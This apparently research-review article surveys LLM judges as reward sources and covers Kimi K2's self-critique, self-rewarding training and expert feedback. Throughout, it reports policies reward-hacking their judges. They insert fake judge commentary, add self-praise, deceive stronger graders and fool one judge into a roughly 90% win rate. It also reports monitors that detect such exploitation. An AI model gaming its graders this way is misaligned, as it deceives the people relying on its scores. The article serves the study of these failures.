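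The most basic bias of LLM judges is towards answers that look right. Zhou showed the same wrong answers to judges from three model families. A Llama model accepted 48% of the wrong answers the policy gave before it had trained on its own judgments, and 57% of the new ones it gave after one round of training. The rate rose from 65% to 91% for a Qwen model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Only the Qwen model had supplied the reward, so the policy had learned to make errors that other judges also miss.

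Wang examined 220 accepted answers that the marking program had marked wrong and found that most had errors of substance, not formatting: 127 had an incorrect setup, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 had a misread quantity. The rest were mostly correct answers that the program had misread or answers to problems where the reference was debatable.

The evidence on length is mixed. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to criticise solutions for a judge, and without a word limit it wrote longer critiques until it won almost every time. But in 11 of Wang's 12 pairings, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, and in the other pairing they were about as long. In Zhou's experiment, the accepted wrong answers became shorter with training, so correcting the judge for length would not have helped.

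Judges can also be influenced by what an answer says about its own assessment. In Google DeepMind's standard training run, the policy began adding commentary written as if it came from the judge. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. All these rates come from policies that training pushed to find a weakness in the judge, so they indicate what such training can produce, not how often a judge errs on ordinary answers.

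### Stronger judges

Using a stronger judge usually helps, but no judge in these experiments was strong enough. In Wang's results, replacing the 1.5B Qwen judge with the 7B one reduced the depth of exploitation for the 0.5B policy from 0.98 to 0.37. But late in training the 7B judge accepted about half of wrong answers, and neither policy became detectably more accurate when trained with it.

Judges that reason before giving a score do better on most tests. To see whether they also provide better rewards, Liu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, used scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller judges on these scores, then used those judges to train policies on open-ended prompts. Policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning showed ordinary over-optimisation, even when the judges were given a rubric written by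 gpt-oss-120b.

Policies trained with judges that had learned to imitate the large model's reasoning as well as its scores got very high scores from the large model, but they did so by deceiving it instead of answering well. The researchers discovered this only when they read the answers. Until then, the problem had seemed solved. They had already written a rule against such answers into the large model's instructions. The deception also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which grades the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. There, one of these policies, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

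This undermines measuring true quality with a stronger grader, as most experiments in earlier sections did. If the small judge learns the large one's weaknesses as well as its standards, the policy can exploit both judges, and the two scores will rise together. Running the reasoning judge also took as many GPUs as training the policy.

### KL penalties and gradient regularisation

Another approach is to change the training instead of the judge. Liu and colleagues did not see better results with a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty can make training succeed where it would otherwise collapse, but that another penalty works better.

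Their method, gradient regularisation, is based on the idea that errors in a scorer often form narrow peaks. If a few stray brackets raise an answer's score sharply, the score is probably wrong, because real quality rarely changes that much with so small an edit. The training algorithm already calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which adjusting the policy's parameters raises the reward fastest. Its length shows how steeply the reward rises. The new objective subtracts a charge for steepness:

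average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the charge. To find out how the steepness is changing, the algorithm takes a small trial step along the gradient and calculates the gradient again. In one experiment this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when writing the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that graded answers from 1 to 5. Unlike Wang's judges, this one was given the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved and includes, for comparison, a program that checks the answer.

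| Training | 0.5B policy, LLM judge | 1.5B policy, LLM judge | 1.5B policy, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost its ability to solve the problems when trained on the judge's reward, even though the judge had the correct answers. A reference answer therefore doesn't prevent this failure if a weak judge can be distracted from it. Gradient regularisation recovered most of the loss, but the best result with the judge was still 5 points below plain training with the program. The figures for the 1.5B policy come from single runs.

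The failure in these runs involved strange formatting, the sort of narrow peak the method is designed to avoid. A KL penalty also works well against text that the starting model would almost never write. It is less clear that either would stop a policy from adding 5, 8 and 28 to make 31, since the starting model already writes fluent errors of that kind. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour a region where the reward is wrong but changes only gradually. They did not find one, but a judge that gives every self-praising answer the same bonus, as in CHERRL, could create one. Nobody has yet reported testing the method with such a judge.

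Gradient regularisation also worked with an ordinary reward model. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty and 44.2% for no penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the answers, so these win rates measure how well the policy's answers agreed with GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, not how people would rate them.

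### Several judges, or one that answers first

Zhou combined the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three approved it. After self-play, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. It would have rejected most of them if the judges made unrelated mistakes. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem either.

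Shared blind spots explain only part of this. In the run with 55%, the three judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%. The panel failed mainly because each judge was by then accepting most wrong answers on its own. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight of one judge's votes on each answer, and their policy still learned to exploit the judge.

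Making the judge state its own answer before assessing the policy's worked much better. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when instructed to recompute the solution and then compare, but only 1.2% when it had to state its own answer first, even though the policy's answer was still visible. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. When this procedure supplied the reward, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers throughout training.

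This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and a question with one answer that two solvers can reach separately. Having a judge write its own short story first does little to help it judge a different one. For open-ended work, the judge could at most establish the facts or figures that an answer should contain, which is close to writing a rubric before reading the answers. Zhou's results also come from a single-author preprint and mostly from small models that could not reason in writing.

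### Critics and monitors

Kenton and colleagues tried to help the judge by giving it a critic. In their version of *debate*, the policy writes a solution as the solver, then argues against it as the critic. The judge reads both and casts eight votes. If six favor the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gains by exposing errors. The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, overtook the judge, a smaller Flash Lite model, early in training.

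On mathematics problems with hidden answers, accuracy under ordinary judging peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With debate, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true correctness reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain of about two points, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

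Debate has weaknesses besides the length problem, which the researchers solved by penalising critiques above 50 to 150 words. Critics facing a weakened judge invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, although the replies were no more honest in style. Kenton and colleagues think debate training still leads players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They have not tested debate on tasks without a definite answer, where a persuasive false argument would be harder to refute.

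A developer can also monitor training to detect when exploitation begins. Wang and colleagues gave a language model tools for reading and analysing logs. This agent compares answers from early and late in training and looks for a feature that has spread among the high-scoring ones. It had access only to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores. In CHERRL's six affected runs, its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error, 82 steps, was for the structural bias, which spread slowly. Simpler monitors that examined each stage of training in isolation missed three of the six runs, because a polite closing or a claim to have met the requirements looks harmless until it appears in nearly every answer.

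## A model that ranks its own answers: Kimi K2

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, judged its own answers during training, whereas most of the judges described so far were separate from the policy. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot describes the training in *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025).

Moonshot used checks wherever it could. It compared answers to mathematics problems and logic puzzles with known answers, ran unit tests on code, and used small programs to check constraints such as length. It couldn't check creative writing, open-ended questions and similar tasks this way. Moonshot's Kimi website gives writing a research report as an example of a task that people usually consider impossible to verify. For these tasks, the company developed what it calls a self-critique rubric reward.

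### From several answers to a reward

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot taught K2 to judge answers by including public and in-house preference data in its supervised training. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as the judge, which Moonshot calls the *critic*. It ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs under a set of rubrics.

Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts the ranking into a reward. One simple option would be to reward each answer with the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four answers and no ties or inconsistent verdicts, the rewards would be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

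The update then minimises this loss, averaged over the answers:

loss = [r − r̄ − τ log (π(y|x) / π_old(y|x))]².

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, π_old is the policy that generated the answers, and τ controls how much the update changes the policy. The loss is zero when the new probability of an answer equals its old probability times e^((r − r̄)/τ). With the rewards above and a made-up τ of 0.5, the target probability is 2.7 times the old one for the best answer and 0.37 times the old one for the worst.

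Unlike GRPO, this formula does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward produce small updates. A reward based only on rank would lose that advantage, because four equally good answers would still get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 if the critic always picked a winner.

Moonshot also keeps training the critic while the policy changes, using the policy's latest answers to tasks with verifiable results. For example, if a program has marked one of two solutions correct, the critic can learn to rank that one higher. The company says that this grounds the critic's more subjective judgments in verifiable data, and that the critic recalibrates its standards as the policy improves.

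Two other parts of the training limit how far the policy can move toward the critic's preferences. Each type of task has a maximum answer length, and the system cuts off and penalises any answer that exceeds it, so padding can raise the score only up to that limit. Moonshot also mixes in training on hand-selected examples of good text, much as Paulus and colleagues combined a ROUGE reward with training to predict the reference.

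### The rubrics and their side effects

The critic works with three kinds of rubric. The *core* rubrics describe the assistant Moonshot wants, one whose answers are clear and relevant, keep a conversation going naturally, and stay objective, without flattery or remarks about the user's question. The *prescriptive* rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment such as "Good question!", and the other forbids any sentence explaining why the answer is good or how it fulfils the request. Moonshot's data team wrote the third kind for particular types of instruction.

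The second prescriptive rule targets the self-praise that exploited the judge in CHERRL. Moonshot expected similar behaviour on tasks with explicit instructions, and added a separate check on those tasks for false claims that an answer followed the instructions.

Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 can weigh the others against its own "internal priors". The company says this helps the critic adapt as the policy changes. This weighing also makes it hard to tell which rubric led to a ranking, as with the implicit method in Scale AI's experiment.

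Moonshot admits that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to the rules, which penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to the critic, which ranks a single clear answer higher when a user asks for a recommendation. K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. The two prescriptive rules that Moonshot prints don't mention hedging, so the penalty must come from other instructions or from how the critic applies these two.

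This side effect could be harmful on questions like the one in RubricBench about savings over 30 years, where the right response was to ask for the missing interest rate. A critic that favors decisive answers might choose the response that made up a rate of 3%.

### How good the finished model was

K2 did well on open-ended tests. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, it had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for the next best model in Moonshot's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the difficult prompts, its win rate was 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%. All the models ran without extended reasoning. In a public ranking based on users' blind votes, K2 was fifth overall and first among open models on 17 July 2025, with just over 3,000 votes.

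The creative-writing score is hard to interpret because a language model assigns it. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons on the same test with answers that deceived the judge. K2 could lead because it writes better or because its critic and the benchmark's judge favor similar writing. The user votes are better evidence of quality, but they cover all kinds of prompts and reflect everything Moonshot did to train the model. Moonshot does not report results for a version of K2 trained without the critic, so the critic's contribution is unknown.

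### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Researchers at Meta and New York University had already trained a model on its own judgments. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability. Developers also usually freeze the reward model, so it can't improve along with the model being trained.

In each round of their method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and grades them by following written instructions for a judge. The system selects pairs of a better and a worse answer and trains the model on them by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO uses the same pairwise loss as a reward model, but replaces the score with a constant times the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy has become to write the answer. The updated model then writes and grades the answers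 for the next round.

Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds of training on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model grades the answers. They report that the model also became better at judging, although they used the pairs to train it only to answer.

Later researchers doubted that a model's judging would keep improving unless it was trained directly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving gives less and less useful feedback and leads to reward hacking. A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore gives the model a third role as a *meta-judge*, which rates the judge's evaluations so that training can improve those too. It also corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding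 Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer.

A meta-judge is the model evaluating its own judgments, so the feedback still comes from the model itself. K2's critic also receives information from outside the model, because a program or a known answer determines which solutions are correct.

### Is judging easier than writing?

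The main argument for self-judging is that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. If the same is true of a language model, its judgments contain information that its answers don't yet reflect, and training can use those judgments to improve the answers. Updating the critic along with the policy also lets it learn from the kind of answers the policy currently writes. Whitehouse and colleagues found that training a judge led to a better policy only when the judge had learned from such answers.

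Some earlier experiments support this. In Google's direct RLAIF for helpful dialogue and in Whitehouse and colleagues' experiment, the policy improved with a copy of the starting model as its judge. Both judges stayed fixed during training, so these results show that a model can learn from its own judgments, but not that the judge improves too.

Zhou's 2026 self-play experiment shows that a model's judgments of its own answers may contain little information about which are correct when it sees no reference answer. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted about 96% of its correct answers to school mathematics problems and 65% of its wrong ones. If it used these judgments to choose between one correct and one wrong answer, and picked at random whenever it accepted or rejected both, it would be right about 66% of the time. After self-play, it still accepted about 96% of correct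 answers but also 91% of wrong ones, which lowers that figure to 53%, barely better than chance.

Over five rounds of training, the judge's acceptance rate stayed near 90%, and the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

Zhou also tested judging without any training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself, and hidden unit tests checked which ones worked. A single program passed its tests 27% of the time. The judge's top-rated program out of 16 passed 29% of the time, barely better than picking at random. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 points for the best of 16.

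The outcome can also depend on chance. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge came to accept many more answers in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed the same. The other two runs showed no such rise, so a developer who ran the experiment only once could have concluded that self-judging was safe.

These were small models, and Zhou's judges judged each answer separately, whereas K2's critic compares answers side by side under written rubrics. K2 is far larger and might judge much better. But its developers can't measure how often it prefers a worse story, because no program can determine which story is better.

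### Shared blind spots and a taste for one's own style

A model that judges its own answers is likely to miss its own errors, because whatever led it to write a false claim will probably also lead it to rate that claim as correct. A critic model from another developer might catch the error.

Zhou tested an outside judge by training a Qwen policy on the verdicts of a Llama model. After training, the judge's acceptance rate was 40 percentage points above true accuracy, compared with 53 to 64 points when Qwen models of various sizes judged themselves. The outside judge seems to have reduced the overestimate without removing it. Part of the difference may come from Llama being a stricter judge rather than a separate model. Before training, Llama accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

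Training can also create errors that other models miss. Zhou counted 255 cases in which judges from three model families all accepted the policy's wrong answer after one round of self-play, but had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

Self-judging may also reinforce a model's own style. The extreme case is a model that simply rewards whatever it was already likely to write. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training, defines the reward this way:

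r = log π(y|x).

Suppose a model writes three different answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we put this reward into the update formula above with τ = 1, each new probability is proportional to the square of the old one. The probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and after a second round the first answer has a probability of 0.87. This helps if the most likely answer is also the best, as it often is in arithmetic. With stories, the model would end up writing the kind it already writes most often nearly every time.

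A critic that writes out a judgment under rubrics doesn't necessarily behave like this, and the guarantees don't apply to it. But K2 can weigh the rubrics against its own priors, so its preferences have some influence, and Moonshot hasn't reported measuring that influence. For creative writing, K2 samples its words more randomly early in training so that it tries different kinds of answers before it settles on one, which may help preserve variety.

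### Does skill at judging carry over?

Moonshot's most ambitious claim is that learning to judge verifiable tasks makes the critic better at judging open-ended ones. Some of the skill probably carries over. A critic that has learned to check calculations should detect a wrong total in a research report, and one that has learned to compare an answer with its instructions can also check whether a short story follows its instructions. It is less obvious how judging equations could teach a critic to recognize a predictable ending.

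Zhou's results show that, even within mathematics, a model can be good at solving problems and still judge solutions poorly. The judge could solve 93% of the problems itself but still accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. Moonshot's approach is more promising than relying on solving skill alone, because it trains the critic on judgments with known results.

However, that training could teach the critic to rely on the wrong cues. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a generative reward model only for choosing the right answer, it chose more accurately but judged individual criteria less accurately. A critic trained on right and wrong solutions might likewise learn cues that predict correctness in mathematics, such as a tidy layout, and then apply them to essays. With R1, DeepSeek found that training focused on reasoning improved mathematics but lowered the Arena-Hard score. This is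 a further reason for caution, although it concerns how well a model answers rather than how well it judges.

Zhou's remedy of having the judge state its own answer first requires a capable judge. In the coding test, it reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's excess acceptance rate from 38 to 23 percentage points. But it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's rate from 59 to 64, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric before reading the answer, but leaves this for future research. K2 partly does this with its rubrics, but the critic can decide how much most of them count.

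Moonshot could test its claim directly by training two critics, one with updates from verifiable tasks and one without, and comparing their rankings of stories with people's rankings. It has not reported such a test, and no other developer appears to have published one.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek adopted a similar approach a year later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. For V4, the company dropped the scalar reward models it had used for R1. Instead, the policy itself acted as a generative reward model, using rubrics to help score answers to hard-to-check tasks.

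DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to judge answers as well as produce them. The company says this makes the scores "highly robust" and needs only a "minimal" set of human annotations. It doesn't say how many annotations it used, how accurate the scores are or what reward it used to train the judging. Moonshot is more open about its rubrics, publishing the core and prescriptive ones and describing their side effects. It also says where the data for the critic's continuing training comes from, but not how much it used.

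*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SKT, presents a model with 688 billion parameters. In the introduction, SKT briefly states that reinforcement learning improved instruction following, agreement with human preferences, tool use and safety together "under a shared reward framework". This could mean that a single judge scores all four or that separate scores are combined in a weighted sum, as in GPT-4o. The difference matters because a weighted sum can fail when one signal outweighs the others.

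DeepSeek's published results, like Moonshot's, are for the finished model. V4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.5% of comparisons of Chinese creative writing quality, but on the hardest writing prompts it lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by 52.0% to 45.9%. The scorer's effect is even harder to judge from these results than from K2's, because DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models and then trained the final model to imitate them.

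DeepSeek had people compare the work of V4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese without knowing which model had produced it. V4 won or tied 63% of the time. The company used people because automated metrics "usually fall short" on open-ended work, yet an automated scorer had supplied the reward for such work in training. Having the same people rank a few hundred of the answers from training would show how often they agree with the scorer. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot gives such a figure in describing its method. The two companies also don't report human ratings from successive stages of training, which could show whether quality stopped rising before the model's own scores did.

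## How much expert feedback is still needed: short stories and research plans

Kimi K2's critic learns from tasks with known answers. Stories and research plans have no known answers, so people who can tell good work from bad have to correct the scorers. Ye and Benton, of Stanford University and Anthropic, measured how few expert judgments are needed to keep a weak automatic scorer useful.

### Training in rounds

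The scorer starts as a copy of the model being trained, with instructions to grade answers. The model trains against the scorer until the expert's scores for the model's answers begin to fall. The researchers then pause training, collect the expert's written criticism of fresh answers, use it to update the scorer and resume training. They check the expert's scores often because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

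The experiments used two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word short stories on 500 suggested topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read about 300 proposals for research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). For each proposal, it planned the best first experiment that a researcher could finish in about a week.

The "expert" in both tasks was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, so the experiments did not test human raters. Opus wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then scored it from 0 to 100. For the stories, Ye and Benton prompted it to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Its repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

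### The share of the gap recovered

To find out what unlimited expert feedback could achieve, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded answers. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every cheaper method by the share of this gain that it achieved:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score).

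Suppose the stories average 30 points before training and 69 after direct training. If a policy trained with a cheaper scorer reaches 50, it has recovered 20 of the 39 points, or 51% of the gap.

A share of 100% is not the best possible result. Ye and Benton chose the cut-off for direct training by hand, because the policies collapsed into a narrow range of answers when trained further. An expert who grades one story at a time can't penalise a policy for repeating the same story.

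| Scorer | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scorer alone | 8% | 39% |
| Weak scorer with a revised prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned scorer, less feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned scorer, more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

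Even the policies in the first row needed some expert feedback. They over-optimised against the weak scorer within a few hundred steps, so the researchers had the expert check them every 50 to 100 steps to find the best version.

To revise the prompt, Ye and Benton gave a strong model ten answers, each graded by both the expert and the weak scorer, and asked it to write a rubric that would bring the scorer's grades closer to the expert's. For the stories, they generated 20 rubrics this way, compared them on 800 expert-graded stories and averaged the scores from the best three. Every 50 training steps, the expert graded another 100 stories to check for over-optimisation. The whole run took about 3,000 expert gradings, most of them for choosing rubrics and checking the policy rather than for writing the rubrics.

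Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. After that, new rubrics did little to restore the scorer's agreement with the expert, and the policy soon earned close to the maximum score. For Haiku, revised rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt. In both tasks, putting five of the expert's full gradings in the prompt as examples worked worse than using a rubric.

Fine-tuning changed the scorer's parameters so that it learned to reproduce the expert's whole critique and score, and the researchers updated it at fixed intervals. The smallest version for stories began with 3,000 expert gradings and added 1,500 every 500 steps, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. The scorer needed a large first batch because fine-tuning on a few examples made it agree with the expert less than it had before.

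These savings still leave people with a lot of grading. If 3,000 gradings are one-fiftieth of what direct training used, direct training used about 150,000. One-twentieth of that is 7,500, and one-third is 50,000. At five minutes per story, the three methods would take about 250, 625 and 4,200 hours, and the last is about two years of full-time work for one person.

The timing of the feedback also seems to matter. Ye and Benton used the fine-tuned scorers from successive rounds to train new policies from scratch, one per scorer. The scorers from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which was trained only on the untrained policy's stories, did not. All the scorers agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from early in training, but the later scorers agreed better on stories written after several hundred steps. Gao and colleagues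 had predicted that retraining the scorer would help but did not test it. The later scorers were also trained on more gradings in total, which may explain part of their advantage.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and repeated runs on the same data could differ considerably.

### Written criticism against bare scores

In another experiment, Ye and Benton trained a scorer to predict only the expert's number, using as many gradings as the largest fine-tuned version. In every round, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update restored the scorer's agreement with the expert, but that agreement soon collapsed.

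This scorer was also a scalar model, whereas the others wrote an assessment before scoring, so the experiment doesn't separately measure the benefits of learning from criticism and of writing before scoring.

A further test suggests that most of the information is in the expert's critique, not the score. The researchers showed the weak scorer the expert's critique of a story without the score, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to write such assessments without seeing the critique. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as when the scorer also saw the expert's score. This would be convenient for human experts, who could explain what is wrong with a story without deciding whether it deserves 62 or 67.

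### Agreement as a predictor

Developers would like to know whether a scorer is good enough before they spend computing power on training. Ye and Benton calculated that one small update should change the expert's average score roughly in proportion to

average of (expert's score × weak scorer's advantage).

They used a standardised version, the correlation between the expert's advantages and the weak scorer's for answers to the same prompt. Suppose the weak scorer gives four stories advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67, and the expert scores them 50, 60, 70 and 60. The expert's advantages are then −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. Multiplying the pairs and averaging gives a correlation of 0.24. The formula predicts that training will help, even though training on the weak scorer's advantages makes the expert's favourite story, the third, less likely.

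The correlation was useful for choosing between similar scorers, such as two rubrics. It was too optimistic as a forecast, because the calculation nearly always predicted improvement, even at steps where the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that failures such as incoherence or excessive length can lower the score suddenly, while improvements come gradually. Measuring the correlation cleanly also takes about 1,000 expert gradings, and the correlation declines as the policy changes.

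### Checking story scorers with readers

Scorers for creative writing look less reliable when people check them. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On new pairs from the forum, their best models agreed with the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training.

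GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers preferred the one rated best 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. This is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than a random pair. The test is more relevant to training than the previous one, because models wrote the stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on it.

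Written reasoning lowered accuracy in this study from 78% to 72%, which seems to contradict Ye and Benton's result. The results may differ because the reasons came from different sources. Reddit votes come without explanations, so Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write some, which were only guesses at why users had preferred a story. In Ye and Benton's experiment, the expert whose scores the scorer had to match also wrote the criticism.

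Selecting the votes carefully helped. Reward models trained on two larger but less carefully filtered sets, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, levelled off at 65% and 70%.

Professional writers can provide more information per example by editing a text than by choosing between two. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs that a language model had written and experts had improved. Each example contains the paragraph before and after editing, with a quality score for both versions. Because the two versions differ only where an expert saw a problem, the comparison avoids the many differences between separate stories that have nothing to do with quality. For comparison, *RLMR* (2025) describes a creative-writing reward model trained on 200,000 human choices.

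The best of the edit-trained models reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 writing comparisons, while language models without this training barely beat chance. Nine experienced writers who compared revisions ranked by the reward model agreed with its ranking 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. This study and LitBench used their scorers only to select from finished texts, so neither tested how well the scorers work when a policy is trained against them.

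Fine-tuning a judge may also lose its effect as the policy being trained changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies story scorers used in training, raises the possibility that fine-tuned judges drift back towards their original models' preferences on unfamiliar stories. The paper does not establish whether this happens, and it measures story quality with another model, trained on Reddit votes.

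For a similar reason, *POLARIS* (2026) uses a leading language model to grade each long story against a detailed rubric instead of training a scorer. The rubric's negative criteria come from comparing AI stories with human ones, so human writing influences the score even though no person grades the policy's stories.

### Which readers count as experts

The amount of feedback needed also depends on whose judgment the scorer should learn. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare short passages in the style of famous authors. Trained writers wrote some of the passages, and AI models generated the others from prompts.

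When judging quality, the trained readers chose the human passages more often, while the general readers more often chose the AI ones. The odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.13 times the odds of choosing the human one for the trained readers, and 1.82 times for the general readers. A scorer that learned from the general readers would therefore reward much of what the trained readers disliked. The trained group included the writers of the human passages, although nobody judged their own work.

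General readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When agreement is that low, one reader's choice is weak evidence of what the group prefers, so a scorer needs many more choices to learn from. *LitBench* partly avoids this problem because each vote count combines many readers' choices.

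After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, though general readers did so by a wider margin. Judgments of AI writing therefore depend on the texts as well as the readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) examines five collections of such judgments and also attributes their conflicting results to features of the text and differences between groups of readers.

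An LLM judge's own preferences can affect its scores. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed OLMo-2 models through successive stages of training, which made their writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. This is mildly reassuring about models that judge their own work. But when the researchers asked which story was more *creative*, every trained judge failed a basic check that the untrained models passed, so a single word in the grading instructions can matter.

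### Research plans rated by researchers

The human evidence is better for research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta (2025) had a language model extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of thousands of published papers. They then trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for these goals. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans using the criteria, which the model being trained couldn't see. The expertise came from the papers, and no human graded a plan during training.

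The researchers used human experts only for a final test. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts, and for each of 100 goals, three of them compared the plans from before and after training. At 45 minutes per comparison, this took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons (±5.3 points), and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

But they judged the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 43.7%. The training scores help explain this. The copy of Qwen rated the plans increasingly economical in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for the reward, rated them less so. After about step 120, the two models' overall scores also diverged. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100.

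A stronger model was thus a good enough substitute for the experts to reveal a general trend, which supports Ye and Benton's use of Opus. It was much less reliable on individual plans. The majority verdict of three leading models agreed with the experts' consensus at only 0.297 on the same 0-to-1 scale, which would mean agreeing about 65% of the time if each plan were equally likely to win. Human experts would probably also have given noisier feedback than Opus, so the savings that Ye and Benton measured may not hold when people give the feedback.

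Time is another obstacle. Ye and Benton's smaller fine-tuning run for research plans began with 3,000 graded plans. In Goel and colleagues' work, comparing two plans took 45 minutes, or 22.5 minutes per plan. At that rate, grading this first batch alone would take about 1,125 hours.

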